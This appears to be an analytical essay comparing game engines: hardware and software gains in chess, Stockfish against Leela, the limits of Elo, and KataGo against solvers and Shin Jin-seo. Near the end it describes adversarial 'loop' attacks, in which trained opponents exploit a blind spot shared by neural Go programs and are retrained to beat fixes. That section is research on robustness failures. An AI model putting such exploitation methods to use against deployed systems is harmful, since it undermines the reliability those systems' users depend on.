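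That jump reflects both an abrupt improvement in software and an abrupt change of computer, which shows how hard the list is to interpret. Katja Grace (2013) points out in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that the SSDF introduced the Q6600 and Rybka 3 at the same time. The new computer had four times as many cores at twice the speed and a 64-bit operating system, and the average program gained 120 points from it. Rybka 3 also caused a large jump on lists that had kept their hardware the same.

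The list also contains the means to correct for this, because the SSDF tested some programs on both the outgoing and the incoming machine. Averaging their gains in Sandin and Haworth's list gives an estimate of what each change of hardware was worth:

| Change of test computer | Programs compared | Average gain in Elo | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 486 to Pentium 90 | 8 | 69 | 36–109 |
| Pentium 90 to Pentium 200 | 5 | 79 | 62–95 |
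| Pentium 200 to K6-2 (450 MHz) | 5 | 69 | 34–104 |
| K6-2 to Athlon (1.2 GHz) | 13 | 90 | 49–135 |
| Athlon to Q6600 (four cores) | 7 | 112 | 89–126 |
| Q6600 to Ryzen 1800X (eight cores) | 12 | 45 | 16–88 |

The six hardware changes add up to 464 points. The best program on the fastest 486 was rated 2,269, which is 1,289 points below Stockfish 11 on the Ryzen. Hardware therefore accounts for 36% of the rise and software for 64%. This method measures the value of each period's hardware with programs from that period, so it does not require choosing whether hardware or software changes first over the whole 25 years or so.

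In the same figures, moving from the Pentium 90 to the Q6600 added 350 points, less than half of Hyatt's estimate of 800, though the Q6600 was slower than his six-core machine. The best rating rose by 810 points between those two computers, from 2,388 to 3,198 for Rybka 4. Software therefore accounts for the other 460 points, or 57% of the gain, even though the period is close to Hyatt's.

The SSDF list has since become harder to use for separating hardware gains from software gains. In *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31*, Sandin ranked Leela Chess Zero first with 3,586 and Stockfish 16 second with 3,582, but Leela ran on a graphics card and Stockfish on an eight-core Ryzen processor. Correcting for hardware by running the same program on both machines doesn't work well when the engines need different kinds of chips.

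Long-run correlations can suggest a much larger role for hardware. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected ratings and computing power for chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, and computing power explained 88% of the variation in strength. They leave the remaining 12% for other causes, such as better algorithms.

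The 88% doesn't measure hardware's share of progress. Computing power and software both improved over time, so programs with more computing power also tended to have better software, and the regression's estimate for computing power includes the effect of both. In the same data, Elo rose by 37.6 points a year and computing power by a factor of 10^0.14 a year. Dividing one trend by the other gives 37.6 / 0.14 = 269 points per tenfold increase in computing power, close to the regression's 242, and the result would be the same whatever had caused the rise in Elo. Results vary widely in tests that change only the amount of computation. Rebel gained about 120 points per tenfold increase, Stockfish 3 gained about 210, and Hyatt's estimate for Crafty corresponds to about 270.

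### Engines with trained evaluators

Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, began to replace the engine's handcrafted evaluation with an efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE, which it used by default. The network's inputs describe which pieces stand on which squares, and its first layer is by far the largest. A move changes only a few inputs, so the engine updates the first layer's previous output with a few additions and subtractions instead of recomputing it. The remaining layers are tiny. An ordinary processor can therefore still evaluate millions of positions a second, which alpha-beta search needs.

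The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates successive versions of Stockfish at three speeds of play:

| Version | Short games | Long games | Very long games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 11 (January 2020) | 3,158 | 3,383 | 3,440 |
| Stockfish 12 (September 2020, first with NNUE) | 3,326 | 3,488 | 3,530 |
| Stockfish 17 (September 2024) | 3,522 | 3,617 | 3,638 |
| Stockfish 18 (January 2026) | 3,553 | 3,627 | 3,665 |

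Version 12 gained 168 points in short games and 90 in very long ones. Other changes in the release may account for some of that, but another engine improved by a similar amount. Wasp 5.0, which evaluates positions with a neural network, had a first rating 114 points above the previous version's on the same computer, though it was based on only 120 games (*The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2022-01*, 2022).

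The smaller Elo gain in long games may still be equivalent to a larger increase in computation, as with KataGo's search changes. If doubling the speed adds 70 Elo in short games, a gain of 168 Elo is equivalent to 5.3 times as much computation. If doubling it adds only 30 Elo in very long games, a gain of 90 Elo is equivalent to 8 times as much.

Progress has continued at a slower pace. The Stockfish developers measured a gain of up to 46 points for version 18 over version 17, and up to 44 more for version 19, also released in 2026. These figures are probably too high because they come from matches between versions of the same engine. Stockfish's own tests showed a gap of about 631 points between versions 3 and 13, while CCRL's showed 379. Similarly, the Computer Chess Index rates version 18 only 10 to 31 points above version 17, depending on the speed of play.

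The two releases also changed the network's inputs. Version 18 added inputs that indicate which pieces are under threat, and version 19 removed redundant ones and added others for pairs of pawns. These are improvements in architecture, and users benefit from them without buying a faster computer.

The knowledge in the network, however, comes from a great deal of computation. According to the release notes for version 18, Stockfish's developers trained its network on more than 100 billion positions of evaluation data from Leela Chess Zero. For version 19, they used hundreds of billions of positions, all re-evaluated with a strong Leela network. If each position takes one evaluation by a network as large as Leela's BT4, at 7.61 billion operations per evaluation, then 100 billion positions take 7.6 × 10^20 operations, or about 9 petaflop/s-days. A desktop computer performing a billion operations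 a second, a generous figure for 1997, would need 24,000 years. This estimate excludes the self-play games that volunteers ran to train Leela.

A match between Stockfish 11 and Stockfish 12 on the same computer holds inference compute fixed but not training compute. The Elo gain counts as software, yet nobody could have produced Stockfish 12's network on the computers of the 1990s, even with today's knowledge. When Christiano designed his test, he preferred to exclude learned knowledge that took more computation than the old engine's developers could have used, or at least to measure its effect separately. Otherwise, he wrote, the experiment could greatly overstate the returns on human research. The tests with Stockfish 3 and Rebel both used Stockfish 13, which has an NNUE network, so their estimates of software's share include some of the gain from training compute.

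Testing changes to an engine also takes computation, and did before neural networks. Most changes to a mature engine are worth a few Elo at most, and programmers can't tell by inspection which ones help. Hyatt's 30,000 games gave a margin of error of about 4 Elo. Halving that margin takes four times as many games, or 120,000. At one minute per game, testing one change would take 83 days on one processor core. Hyatt had two computer clusters that could give him an accurate answer within an hour, and he found that many ideas that sounded good made Crafty weaker. Stockfish's developers rely on processor time donated by volunteers.

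Faster computers therefore help programmers find better software, and they also let the finished engine search deeper. A match on equal hardware counts all of the first effect as software progress. Separating the contribution of the programmers' ideas from that of the hardware used to test them would require a record of the computation used for testing over the years, and none of the hardware-and-software comparisons includes one.

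## How do two differently built chess engines, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, compare?

Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero have finished close together in most of their matches since 2019, although they search differently, use very different networks and run on different kinds of chip. The different chips make the results hard to interpret, because there is no agreed way to give the two engines equal computation.

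Stockfish uses alpha-beta search with a network small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor. The release notes for Stockfish 18 report speeds of over 500 million positions a second on the largest machines. In *Ryzen 9000 series for chess* (2025), Jouni, a regular on the TalkChess forum, reported peaks of 1.2 billion in endgames.

Leela uses tree search with a large transformer on graphics cards. Its BT4 network needs 7.61 billion operations per position, and in 2025 Leela played tournament games on eight RTX 5090 cards. If we assume that each card sustains 100 trillion operations a second, the eight together would evaluate about 105,000 positions a second. Stockfish would examine nearly 5,000 positions for each one that Leela evaluates.

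### AlphaZero against Stockfish

Leela's developers set out to reproduce AlphaZero, so the comparison between the two designs begins with AlphaZero's matches against Stockfish. In December 2017 DeepMind announced that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish 8 with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, a lead of 100 Elo. In another 1,200 games, starting from 12 popular human openings, it won 290, drew 886 and lost 24, a lead of 78 Elo.

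Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected to the match conditions. Both programs had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use its designed ability to save time for critical positions. It ran 64 search threads, far more than its developers had tested thoroughly, with too little memory to support them. The version was also a year old. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura compared the match to a Google supercomputer playing his laptop, though AlphaZero used thousands of chips only in training and played on four.

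DeepMind published a second match in December 2018 that addressed many of these objections. Stockfish had 44 processor cores, 32 GB of memory instead of 1 GB, and endgame tables. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, drew 839 and lost 6. Its lead fell to 52 Elo, but it was still clearly the stronger program under those conditions.

DeepMind also varied the thinking time and found that Stockfish needed ten times as much as AlphaZero to match its strength. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so closing a 52-point gap implies a gain of about 16 Elo per doubling. This is close to the 17 Elo that hippke measured for each of the last two doublings with Stockfish 8. The factor of ten measures AlphaZero's lead in terms of Stockfish's thinking time, not how four TPUs compare with 44 processor cores.

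Mark Lefler, a developer of the engine Komodo, pointed out that Stockfish had improved a lot since the version DeepMind tested. His colleague Larry Kaufman expected the newest Stockfish to beat AlphaZero under tournament conditions. He also predicted that the strongest engine would probably combine a neural network with alpha-beta search. Stockfish 12 combined the two less than two years later.

### Results from 2019 to 2026

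AlphaZero never played in public tournaments, but Leela does. The most informative results come from the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), whose seasons end in a 100-game final between the two best engines. Leela entered in April 2018 on an ordinary processor and lost 25 of 28 games in the lowest division. After more training and a move to graphics cards, it lost the final that ended in February 2019 by a single point. These are all the finals between the two engines:

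| Season | Stockfish–Leela | Stockfish's lead in Elo | Leela's graphics cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (2018–19) | 50.5–49.5 | 3 | – |
| 15 (2019) | 46.5–53.5 | −24 | – |
| 17 (2020) | 47.5–52.5 | −17 | 4 × RTX 2080 Ti |
| 18 (2020) | 53.5–46.5 | 24 | 4 × V100 |
| 19 (2020) | 54.5–45.5 | 31 | 4 × V100 |
| 20 (2020–21) | 53–47 | 21 | 4 × V100 |
| 21 (2021) | 56–44 | 42 | 4 × V100 |
| 23 (2022) | 58.5–41.5 | 60 | 2 × A100 |
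| 24 (2023) | 52–48 | 14 | 2 × A100 |
| 25 (2023) | 52–48 | 14 | 2 × A100 |
| 26 (2024) | 57–43 | 49 | 2 × A100 |
| 27 (2024–25) | 58.5–41.5 | 60 | 2 × A100 |
| 28 (2025) | 57.5–42.5 | 53 | 8 × RTX 5090 |

Leela Chess Zero's record of seasons 17 to 26 gives an error margin of 33 to 49 Elo points for each final, so most of the changes from one final to the next could be chance. The combined result of the nine finals since Stockfish adopted a neural network, from season 19 on, is more reliable. Stockfish scored 499 out of 900 in those finals, a lead of 38 Elo with an error margin of about 15.

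The organisers choose the openings, and each engine plays every opening once with each colour. Without preset openings, engines this strong draw almost every game. In a 2025 TCEC blitz match from the normal starting position, 99 of 100 games were drawn, and Leela won the other because Stockfish ran out of time, according to *Finally LCZero wins Stockfish in 100 games match* (2025). The lead of 50 or 60 Elo in recent finals therefore depends on starting from positions that give one side a real chance of winning.

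In the season 28 final, Leela won five pairs of games and lost both games of one pair, partly because it ran out of time in a drawn position, according to the blog My TCEC Experience (2025). Stockfish won 36 games, drew 43 and lost 21 overall, which means that it won 19 pairs. Each engine won one game in 16 other pairs, and both games were drawn in the remaining ten. Counting by pairs removes the advantage that an opening gives to one colour and cuts the margin of error from 53 Elo points to about 34, so Stockfish's lead of 53 points is unlikely to be chance.

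Leela did not qualify for the latest TCEC Superfinal, which ended in April 2026. Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* gives the qualifying scores as 35 for Stockfish, 34 for the newcomer Reckless and 31 for Leela, from 56 games each. Stockfish then beat Reckless 59–41 in the final (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*). Leela had scored 50% against Stockfish in the qualifying division, but Uri Blass, in *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026), dismissed that result because it was based on so few games. Stockfish beat Leela 12.5–11.5 in the final of the TCEC Cup, a knockout event, in November 2026.

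Leela has done worse recently in Chess.com's Computer Chess Championship, where games are much shorter. Leela won five editions in 2019 and 2020, but Stockfish has won every main event since late 2020. In the 2025–26 edition, Leela finished fifth in blitz and rapid and ninth in the fastest games. Jouni writes in *Lzero is number 5. engine?* that Leela searches about ten times faster on TCEC's hardware than on Chess.com's. Slower hardware could explain why Leela ranks lower at Chess.com than at TCEC. It is less likely to explain Leela's fall from second to fifth in rapid within about a year, which may instead reflect its rivals' progress.

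### Why no match gives them equal computation

Stockfish is suited to a CPU and Leela to a graphics card. A graphics card is fast when it performs the same calculation on thousands of numbers at once, as Leela's large transformer requires, so Leela evaluates each position very slowly on a CPU. Stockfish would leave most of a graphics card unused, because its alpha-beta search uses each result to decide what to examine next and its network changes only a few numbers after each move.

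At the 2022 World Chess Software Championship, every program ran on the same model of AMD laptop processor. Leela Chess Zero finished third with 6.5 points out of 10, half a point behind first place. That is surprisingly good for a program that normally relies on graphics cards and had to run without them, but ten games against a mixed field can't show how far it would trail Stockfish on such a machine.

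Organisers who want to use both kinds of chip need some other measure of fairness. One option is price, which appears to favour Stockfish. In *LC0 at position 10-11 in current TCEC and CCC tournaments*, Jouni put the price of eight RTX 5090 cards at about €20,000 and argued that Stockfish performs just as well on a single desktop processor. He didn't report a test, but extra processor cores do seem to add little, since he estimated elsewhere that going from 128 to 256 cores is worth only 1 or 2 Elo. But TCEC's server processors also cost thousands of euros each, so the difference in price there is much smaller. Someone who already owns a gaming computer with a good graphics card can run Leela at no extra cost.

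Chessdom's *Innovations in Top Chess Engine Championship Season 28* (2025) estimates that Leela's eight new graphics cards draw about 3,600 watts in total, compared with about 500 for the two A100s they replaced. Stockfish went from 52 processor cores to 256. Server processors typically draw a few hundred watts each, so the two engines' power budgets were much closer before the upgrade. Leela's share of the points hardly changed, at 44% over the five finals on A100s and 42.5% on the new cards.

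Suppose Stockfish's two new processors together draw 700 watts, about a fifth of the power of Leela's cards. An organiser could equalise power by giving Stockfish five times as many processors. At Jouni's 1 or 2 Elo per doubling, Stockfish would gain at most 5 points. The organiser could instead cut Leela's computation by four fifths, or about 2.4 doublings. If each doubling were worth 50 to 70 Elo, as in Schultz and colleagues' experiments, Leela would lose roughly 120 to 165 points. That estimate is probably far too high for searches as long as TCEC's, and the small effect of the 2025 upgrade suggests a much smaller loss. Still, the two ways of equalising power could lead to quite different results.

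Stockfish's advantage is clearer when compute is measured in arithmetic operations. On the earlier assumption about its cards, Leela performs about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Stockfish's 256 cores each run at up to 3.1 billion cycles a second, for a total of about 8 × 10¹¹. Even at 100 operations per cycle, a generous estimate for a program that spends much of its time on other work, Stockfish would perform about a tenth as many operations as Leela. In *TCEC S29 division P started* (2026), Dann Corbit agreed with another member's criticism of Leela's design if the measure is operations per Elo point.

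But the operations aren't equivalent. Leela mostly does large batches of 16-bit multiplications, which graphics cards handle very efficiently, while Stockfish does its operations in small groups between decisions. Counting positions instead of operations would make Leela look thousands of times as efficient as Stockfish. Which engine is more efficient therefore depends on which resource is scarce.

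### What a small gap implies

The history of the two projects suggests that design affects strength, even among well-developed engines with ample computation. Switching to transformers gained Leela about 110 Elo in very fast games, and Stockfish 12 gained 90 to 168 Elo over its predecessor. The engines stayed close because both kept changing. If either project had kept its 2019 design while the other improved, the gap would probably be much larger than 38 Elo.

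The table of finals may also understate the gap, because it includes only seasons in which Leela qualified. When Leela misses the final because it falls behind other engines, as in 2026, the table doesn't show a large defeat.

More plausibly, the projects found two efficient combinations of search, network and hardware. Stockfish makes up for a less accurate evaluation by searching many more positions, while Leela searches fewer positions but evaluates them more accurately. TCEC gives each engine a powerful machine of the kind it needs, so the small gap shows that both designs work well with plenty of suitable hardware. They may not be equally strong on an ordinary home computer.

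The two projects have also borrowed from each other since Leela began. Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, led the launch of Leela by adapting the Go program Leela Zero. In 2024 the release notes for Stockfish 17 described Leela's open data as "essential" for training Stockfish's networks, and versions 18 and 19 relied on Leela's evaluations too. When Leela's developers train a better network, Stockfish's developers can use it to train theirs, so it is difficult for Leela to gain a lasting lead from more accurate evaluations.

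But borrowed training data can't explain why the gap was small to begin with, because the two engines were already close before Stockfish had a network to train. In the four finals from season 14 to season 18, Stockfish still used a handcrafted evaluation, and neither engine led by more than 24 Elo. The data may have since helped Stockfish move ahead and stay there.

This shared data also complicates comparisons of training compute. By June 2025, Leela had played more than 2.5 billion games against itself on volunteers' computers. By November 2026, Stockfish's volunteers had contributed more than 20,900 years of processor time, playing 10.3 billion games to test changes to the program. Stockfish's networks learn from Leela's evaluations, so some of the computation behind Leela's games also belongs in Stockfish's total. Adding it to both totals would count it twice, and there is no obvious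 way to divide it.

Engines with similar designs can also differ more in strength than Stockfish and Leela do. In the 2026 qualifying division, the seven engines other than Leela all used alpha-beta search on the same processors, with the same time limits. Their scores ranged from 35 points for Stockfish to 21 for Berserk, a difference of very roughly 150 Elo. Computation during play can't explain that gap, although differences in training and testing might. The engines may be getting closer in strength, however. After the 2025 season, Chessdom observed that the gaps in the division were shrinking and expected at least six engines to compete for a place in the next final. Reckless reached that final within about a year of finishing 22nd in its first TCEC event.

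## Do equal ratings mean equal ability?

In their finals since late 2020, Stockfish and Leela have been about 38 Elo apart, and other chess engines are getting closer to them. There is evidence for three explanations of why the ratings are so close. The best programs may be approaching perfect play, which would leave little room for them to differ. Draws may also hide differences in skill, or the programs may share a weakness that none of them exploits in the others.

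### Draws in chess

Most games between strong chess engines end in a draw, which limits how far apart their ratings can be. If a fraction d of the games end in a draw and the better engine wins all the others, it scores 1 − d/2. By the Elo formula, its lead is then

largest lead = 400 × log₁₀((2 − d) / d)

| Share of draws | Highest possible score | Largest possible lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
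| 84% | 58% | 56 |
| 90% | 55% | 35 |
| 99% | 50.5% | 3 |

In its second match against Stockfish, AlphaZero drew 84% of the games and won 96% of the rest. Its lead of 52 Elo was close to the largest possible with that many draws.

Unbalanced openings, which each engine plays from both sides, can reveal differences in strength between engines that always draw from the normal starting position. Suppose a player loses from the normal position only after two small mistakes, but the worse side in an unbalanced opening loses after one. Engine A makes one such mistake in 10% of its games and engine B in 20%, and neither ever makes two in a game. Every game from the normal position is then a draw, so the engines look equal. In the unbalanced opening, if we ignore mistakes by the side with the advantage, A wins 20% of its games with the better side, loses 10% with the worse side, and draws the rest.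 Counting a draw as half a point, A scores 60% and 45%, an average of 52.5%, which is a lead of 17 Elo.

An opening can also be too unbalanced. If the side it favors always wins, each engine wins one game of every pair and the gap in their scores disappears again.

Two engines can draw a game in which both missed a win, so frequent draws don't prove that they play perfectly. Researchers have computed perfect play for chess endgames with few pieces, which allows a direct check of an engine's moves. *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) summarises earlier tests of Leela on such endgames. More training and deeper search both helped Leela find the best moves, but even with deep search, the strongest network available was far from solving some difficult five-piece positions.

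A game program's reputation can overstate how close it is to perfect play. In 2002, researchers solved the board game Awari, a close relative of Oware, and found that its top programs, Marvin and Softwari, played a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time, although people had assumed both were almost perfect.

### KataGo against a perfect opponent

Nobody can compute perfect play for a whole game of full-size Go, but some endgames are solvable. Husna and Müller used a solver that first finds the stones and territory that are already safe. It then splits the rest of the board into regions that don't affect one another, analyses each one and combines the results. It can solve endgames that last more than 60 moves.

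Their hardest positions were 22 composed problems in which White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. A second version of these problems separates the regions more clearly. They created easier positions by following perfect play from some of the problems and by removing regions from one of them. They then tested a small KataGo network with 6 blocks and a large one with 18, which KataGo's own ratings put 6,390 points higher. The percentages show how often each network chose a correct move:

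| Positions | Small network, no search | Small network, 100 visits | Large network, no search | Large network, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 original problems | 40% | 44% | 58% | 74% |
| 22 modified problems | 35% | 41% | 62% | 77% |
| 126 positions from perfect games | 78% | 84% | 94% | 98% |
| 371 positions with regions removed | 96% | 97% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The hard problems have only one or two correct moves, whereas many of the easier positions have between four and ten.

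Husna and Müller then doubled the search ten times, from 100 visits to 102,400. The small network improved steadily but reached only about 60% on the two hard sets. In their timing test, a visit took 53 times as long with the large network, so the small network's longest search took roughly 19 times as long as 100 visits with the large one. Even with that extra time, the small network solved fewer of the hard problems than the large one did with 100 visits.

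The large network's success rate rose at first and then fell as the search grew. In one problem it found a winning move after 1,600 visits, but a deeper search switched to a losing one. Husna and Müller explain that KataGo gave winning and losing moves similarly high values, so its choice between them was close to random. In another problem, nearly all visits after the first 25,600 went to a losing move.

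The large network, one of KataGo's strong ones, also played against the solver from positions that perfect play would win, using 500 visits per move. It won every game from the positions with regions removed, but only 90.8% of the games from positions in the perfect games.

These results show that KataGo's strength had not reached the limit set by the game, even in endgames simple enough for another program to solve. They don't measure how many mistakes it makes in an ordinary game. Many of its errors came in long corridors, where several moves have nearly the same value and half a point decides the result. In most games the margin is larger, and such errors don't change who wins.

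### Small boards

Wu ran into a similar problem when he used KataGo to study small boards. In the Go Magic interview, he says researchers have proved best play only up to 5×5 or possibly 5×6. People had been trying to work out 7×7 since at least the 1990s. KataGo confirmed many of their lines but found an unexpected move, several moves into one variation, that gains Black a point under Japanese rules.

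On 9×9, KataGo's evaluations kept changing as Wu explored further. It found refutations of its own earlier play and gave evaluations that looked doubtful when he followed the lines. He later trained a network specifically for 9×9, which was much better but still gave many side lines around a 70% chance of winning. A program that had solved the game would rate every position as a certain win, loss or draw, so a 70% rating means the network has not solved that position.

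Wu guesses that the best programs probably play optimally most of the time on 9×9, given a specialised network, a very strong graphics card and millions of playouts per move. If he is right, results among top programs on that board are close mostly because there is little room to play better. There is no comparable reason to think that programs with similar ratings are close to perfect on the full-size board.

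### Shin Jin-seo's handicap match

The best human players are another possible reference point. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul with a two-stone handicap. He had two black stones on the board before KataGo's first move, and KataGo received half a point of compensation instead of the usual 7 or so. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* puts his starting advantage at about 18.5 points and gives the results:

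| Date | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | 245 |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *인간 승리···신진서, AI 카타고에 두 점 접바둑 1패 후 2승 '역전 우승'*, the Go server Tygem ran KataGo on four RTX 3090 graphics cards and allowed it 20 seconds per move. Shin had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds per move. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that KataGo had to stop computing while Shin was thinking. Neither article identifies the network Shin played, so it can't be placed on KataGo's rating graph.

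The result surprised most people who follow Go. Shin had put his own chances at about 10%, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026). The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that many experts would have considered a single win a success, and that some analysts thought he might need six handicap stones.

A rating gap calculated from the match depends heavily on Shin's estimated chance of winning at the start. AI analysis put that chance at 99%, assuming that both sides then play equally well. A 99% chance corresponds to a lead of 798 Elo, and winning two games out of three corresponds to a lead of 120. If a handicap simply added points to a player's rating, KataGo would be about 680 Elo stronger than Shin. If the chance were 99.9% instead, the gap would be about 1,080 Elo.

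Three games also leave a player's strength very uncertain. A player with only a 14% chance of winning each game would win at least two out of three about one time in twenty, and a player with a 98% chance would lose at least one about as often. Those two players are nearly 1,000 Elo points apart. Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

Even a long match would have the same problem, because a handicap is worth a different amount of Elo at different levels. Beginners often lose an 18-point lead through a single blunder, while a top program almost never does. Holding a lead also takes different skills from winning an even game. Before the match, Shin said he would avoid fighting as much as possible. He gave up only 7 of his 18.5 points in the third game, but that doesn't mean he would have lost an even game by so little, since he didn't need to take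 risks.

KataGo's settings also favoured Shin. The American Go teacher Nate Morse, interviewed by Lantz in *go lives*, describes a handicap mode that KataGo learned from games in which one side had more playouts than the other. The stronger side learned to play moves that an opponent with less search would find hard to answer. Morse says that the organisers turned some of these features down for the match and may turn them up next year. Without them, KataGo chooses moves as if its opponent were as strong as itself, and an 18-point deficit against such an opponent is almost hopeless whatever it plays. Shin noticed that KataGo didn't take desperate risks when it was losing.

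His preparation helped as well. The second game began with a long corner sequence called the flying dagger. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* says that Shin played more than 50 moves of it without error, settling a quarter of the board and leaving KataGo less room to catch up. Morse points out that KataGo had no information that its opponent might have memorised the sequence.

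Morse also thinks Shin calculated variations better than KataGo in all three games, while KataGo was far better at judging which of two good-looking positions was worth more. This is one teacher's opinion, but if he is right, two players with quite different strengths and weaknesses can get similar results at some handicap.

### Groups that form a loop

Go programs have a weakness that didn't show up in their ratings for years. A player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. A group with two separate enclosed points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. An eye can be false if the stones around it aren't properly connected. Wu describes a rule of thumb that an eye is usually false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it.

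This rule fails when a group forms a loop. The stones around an eye may look disconnected near the eye but connect around the other side of the loop, so two eyes that look false can keep the group alive. Programs also misjudge other loop-shaped positions, including races in which each side tries to capture the other's group first. Wu says nobody is entirely sure why, but he thinks it is partly because loops are very rare in training games, so the network applies patterns from ordinary groups.

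Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents to beat KataGo. According to Husna and Müller, these opponents won over 99% of games when KataGo used no search and over 97% when it used some. In the loop attack, KataGo surrounds a small group of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from outside and captures it, while KataGo still treats the ring as safe.

More search helps less than one might expect because most of the positions it evaluates still contain the loop. Unless the search reaches the capture, the network repeats its mistake throughout the search tree. In one game against another program, the loop was complete at move 248 but was not captured until move 335.

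*Vision transformer*, a web page by members of the team that discovered the attack, reports that it also works against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, SAI, Golaxy and FineArt. All these programs use convolutional networks, so the researchers built a vision transformer program to test whether such networks caused the vulnerability. Their program won two of its three games against professionals.

The original attacker won only 2.5% of games against the new program at 512 visits. After further training against the program, the attacker found loops that won 78% of games, even when the program used 65,536 visits. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, also beat the program with a loop attack. Changing the architecture did not remove the weakness, so convolutional networks are not its root cause.

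These results support the view that similar training produces similar players, since programs from different teams, with different architectures, make the same rare mistake. Ratings alone could not show this. The vision transformer program also lost a game to the professional Ryan Li after he played the flying dagger, which had troubled earlier programs. KataGo's developers had dealt with that weakness by training on positions they constructed by hand, which the new program had not trained on.

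Shared mistakes weaken the case that similar ratings reflect a limit of the game. If two programs misjudge loops, neither is likely to set up a loop to exploit the other's mistake. Thousands of games between them would then produce close ratings without revealing the problem.

### Attempts to fix it

KataGo's developers used the same remedy for loops and added constructed examples to its training data. Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the problem unsolved, because a loop can combine with too many other features, such as several groups racing to capture one another or eyes of different sizes. Training can cover most combinations, but an attacker needs only one that it missed. People, by contrast, usually understand the idea after a few examples.

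A network that mixes residual and transformer blocks may help more than a pure transformer. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* compared two ten-block networks trained on a million games by strong human players. One had only residual blocks, while the other also had transformer blocks. Both played 720 games against the original attacker. These games started from positions that already contained a loop, taken from 24 of the attacker's games against KataGo. The attacker beat the residual network in 70% of games and the mixed network in 24%.

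That is a large improvement from architecture alone, so architecture affects how badly a program misjudges loops. However, the researchers did not train the attacker further against the mixed network. The vision transformer lost even less often at first, in 2.5% of games, but lost 78% after the attacker was trained further against it. The test also shows that the weakness doesn't depend on self-play, since the residual network had learned entirely from human games.

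### One rating for every opponent

The loop attack also violates the assumption that rating differences add up. The original attacker wins 97% of its games against KataGo, which puts it 604 Elo above KataGo. It wins 2.5% against the vision transformer at 512 visits, which puts it 636 Elo below that system. Adding the two differences puts the vision transformer about 1,240 Elo above KataGo. But the vision transformer needs 32,768 visits to play at the level of the best professionals, so at 512 visits it would almost certainly lose to a KataGo with enough search to be superhuman.

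Suppose the three programs play one another equally often, and KataGo wins every game against the vision transformer:

| Player | Against KataGo | Against the attacker | Against the vision transformer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | – | 3% | 100% | 51.5% |
| Attacker | 97% | – | 2.5% | 49.8% |
| Vision transformer, 512 visits | 0% | 97.5% | – | 48.8% |

Elo ratings fitted to these results would put all three within about 13 points of each other and predict close matches, even though every pairing is almost completely one-sided. The percentages come from separate experiments, so the exact figure means little, but small corrections would not make the results fit a single scale. Without the attacker in the pool, the ratings would correctly predict that KataGo beats the vision transformer, but they would not show that a weaker program could beat KataGo.
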